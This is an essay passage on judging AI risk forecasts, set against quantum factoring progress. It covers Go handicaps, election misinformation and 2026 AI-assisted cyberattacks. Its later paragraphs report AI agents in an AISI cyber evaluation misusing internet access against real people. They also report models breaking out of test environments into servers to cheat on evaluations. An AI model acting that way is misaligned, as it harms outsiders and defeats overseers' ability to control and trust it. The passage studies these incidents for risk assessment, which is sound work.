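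Go has a built-in form of partial credit, because a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Programs beat professionals with nine extra stones in 2008 and with four in 2012. Someone who watched only even games over those years would have seen only defeats. But in 2014 the best programs still needed four stones, so the handicap record showed rapid progress, then a standstill, and then a sudden victory. The record made Hut's forecast of a century look implausible but didn't provide a reliable date.

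Enthusiasts have been just as wrong. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Some warnings have been wrong too. In January 2024, at the start of a year in which billions of people could vote, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, with AI as a major reason. That December, Meta reported that AI-made content had accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and its checkers surely missed some fakes. Still, the large numbers of AI fakes that many people expected to distort those elections did not appear.

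Cyberattacks are a less settled case. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By 22 September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November the chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had still seen no increase in exploitation to match the number of flaws companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

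Three weeks later the same agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with widely available tools. There had been no wave of new kinds of attack, though the models' performance in tests might lead one to expect it.

These statements measure slightly different things, but they show how late evidence of harm can arrive. Someone who asked in early November to see the damage first would have been told there was no matching rise in exploitation, but the agency later reported that AI-assisted attacks had by then been increasing for about two months.

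### How far the comparison with factoring goes

We can learn almost nothing about progress towards breaking RSA-2048 from quantum computers factoring small numbers. But AI systems are useful long before they are dangerous, and they succeed at many smaller versions of a dangerous task. A model that finds one flaw, or gets halfway through a network, has done something an attacker would value. Asking for a demonstration of danger is therefore much more reasonable in AI than in quantum computing, and such demonstrations have often been possible.

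It is also a reason to take the absence of a demonstration more seriously. If nobody can get a model to do even the easy parts of a task, the model is probably not close to doing the whole task. The novice trial is modest evidence of this kind.

But a model can also fail because of how a test is designed. Mythos Preview could not finish a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder later reported that a newer version had completed both ranges. Testers also limit how much text a model may process in each run. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, and an attacker could pay for more.

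Unlike tests of factoring, tests of dangerous AI abilities can themselves be dangerous. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that the agents misused it in a few runs. The institute paused its highest-risk evaluations while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests. That same summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means.

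More realistic tests are more convincing but also more likely to cause harm. For some dangers, nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test, so anyone who insists on one is asking for the event that the policy is supposed to prevent. A safer approach, used in the novice trial, is to test harmless tasks that need similar skills and accept some doubt about how well the results carry over.

In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in August that the more AI does, the less patience he has for commenters who treat its benefits as a "weird future hypothetical" that he has to prove. He now feels the same about people who doubt quantum advantage, the ability of a quantum computer to outperform ordinary ones at some task. He also noted that AI systems were breaking out of their test environments and into servers, which people worried about AI had been ridiculed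 for predicting.

Aaronson's parallel is about things that machines have already done. In the same post he wrote that large-scale fault tolerance was still in the future and that the usefulness of quantum computers was an open question. He added that AI systems had so far broken in only to cheat on evaluations, and had killed nobody and destroyed no infrastructure. Someone could accept all his examples and still doubt that RSA-2048 will be broken by 2035, or that an AI system will ever cause a catastrophe.
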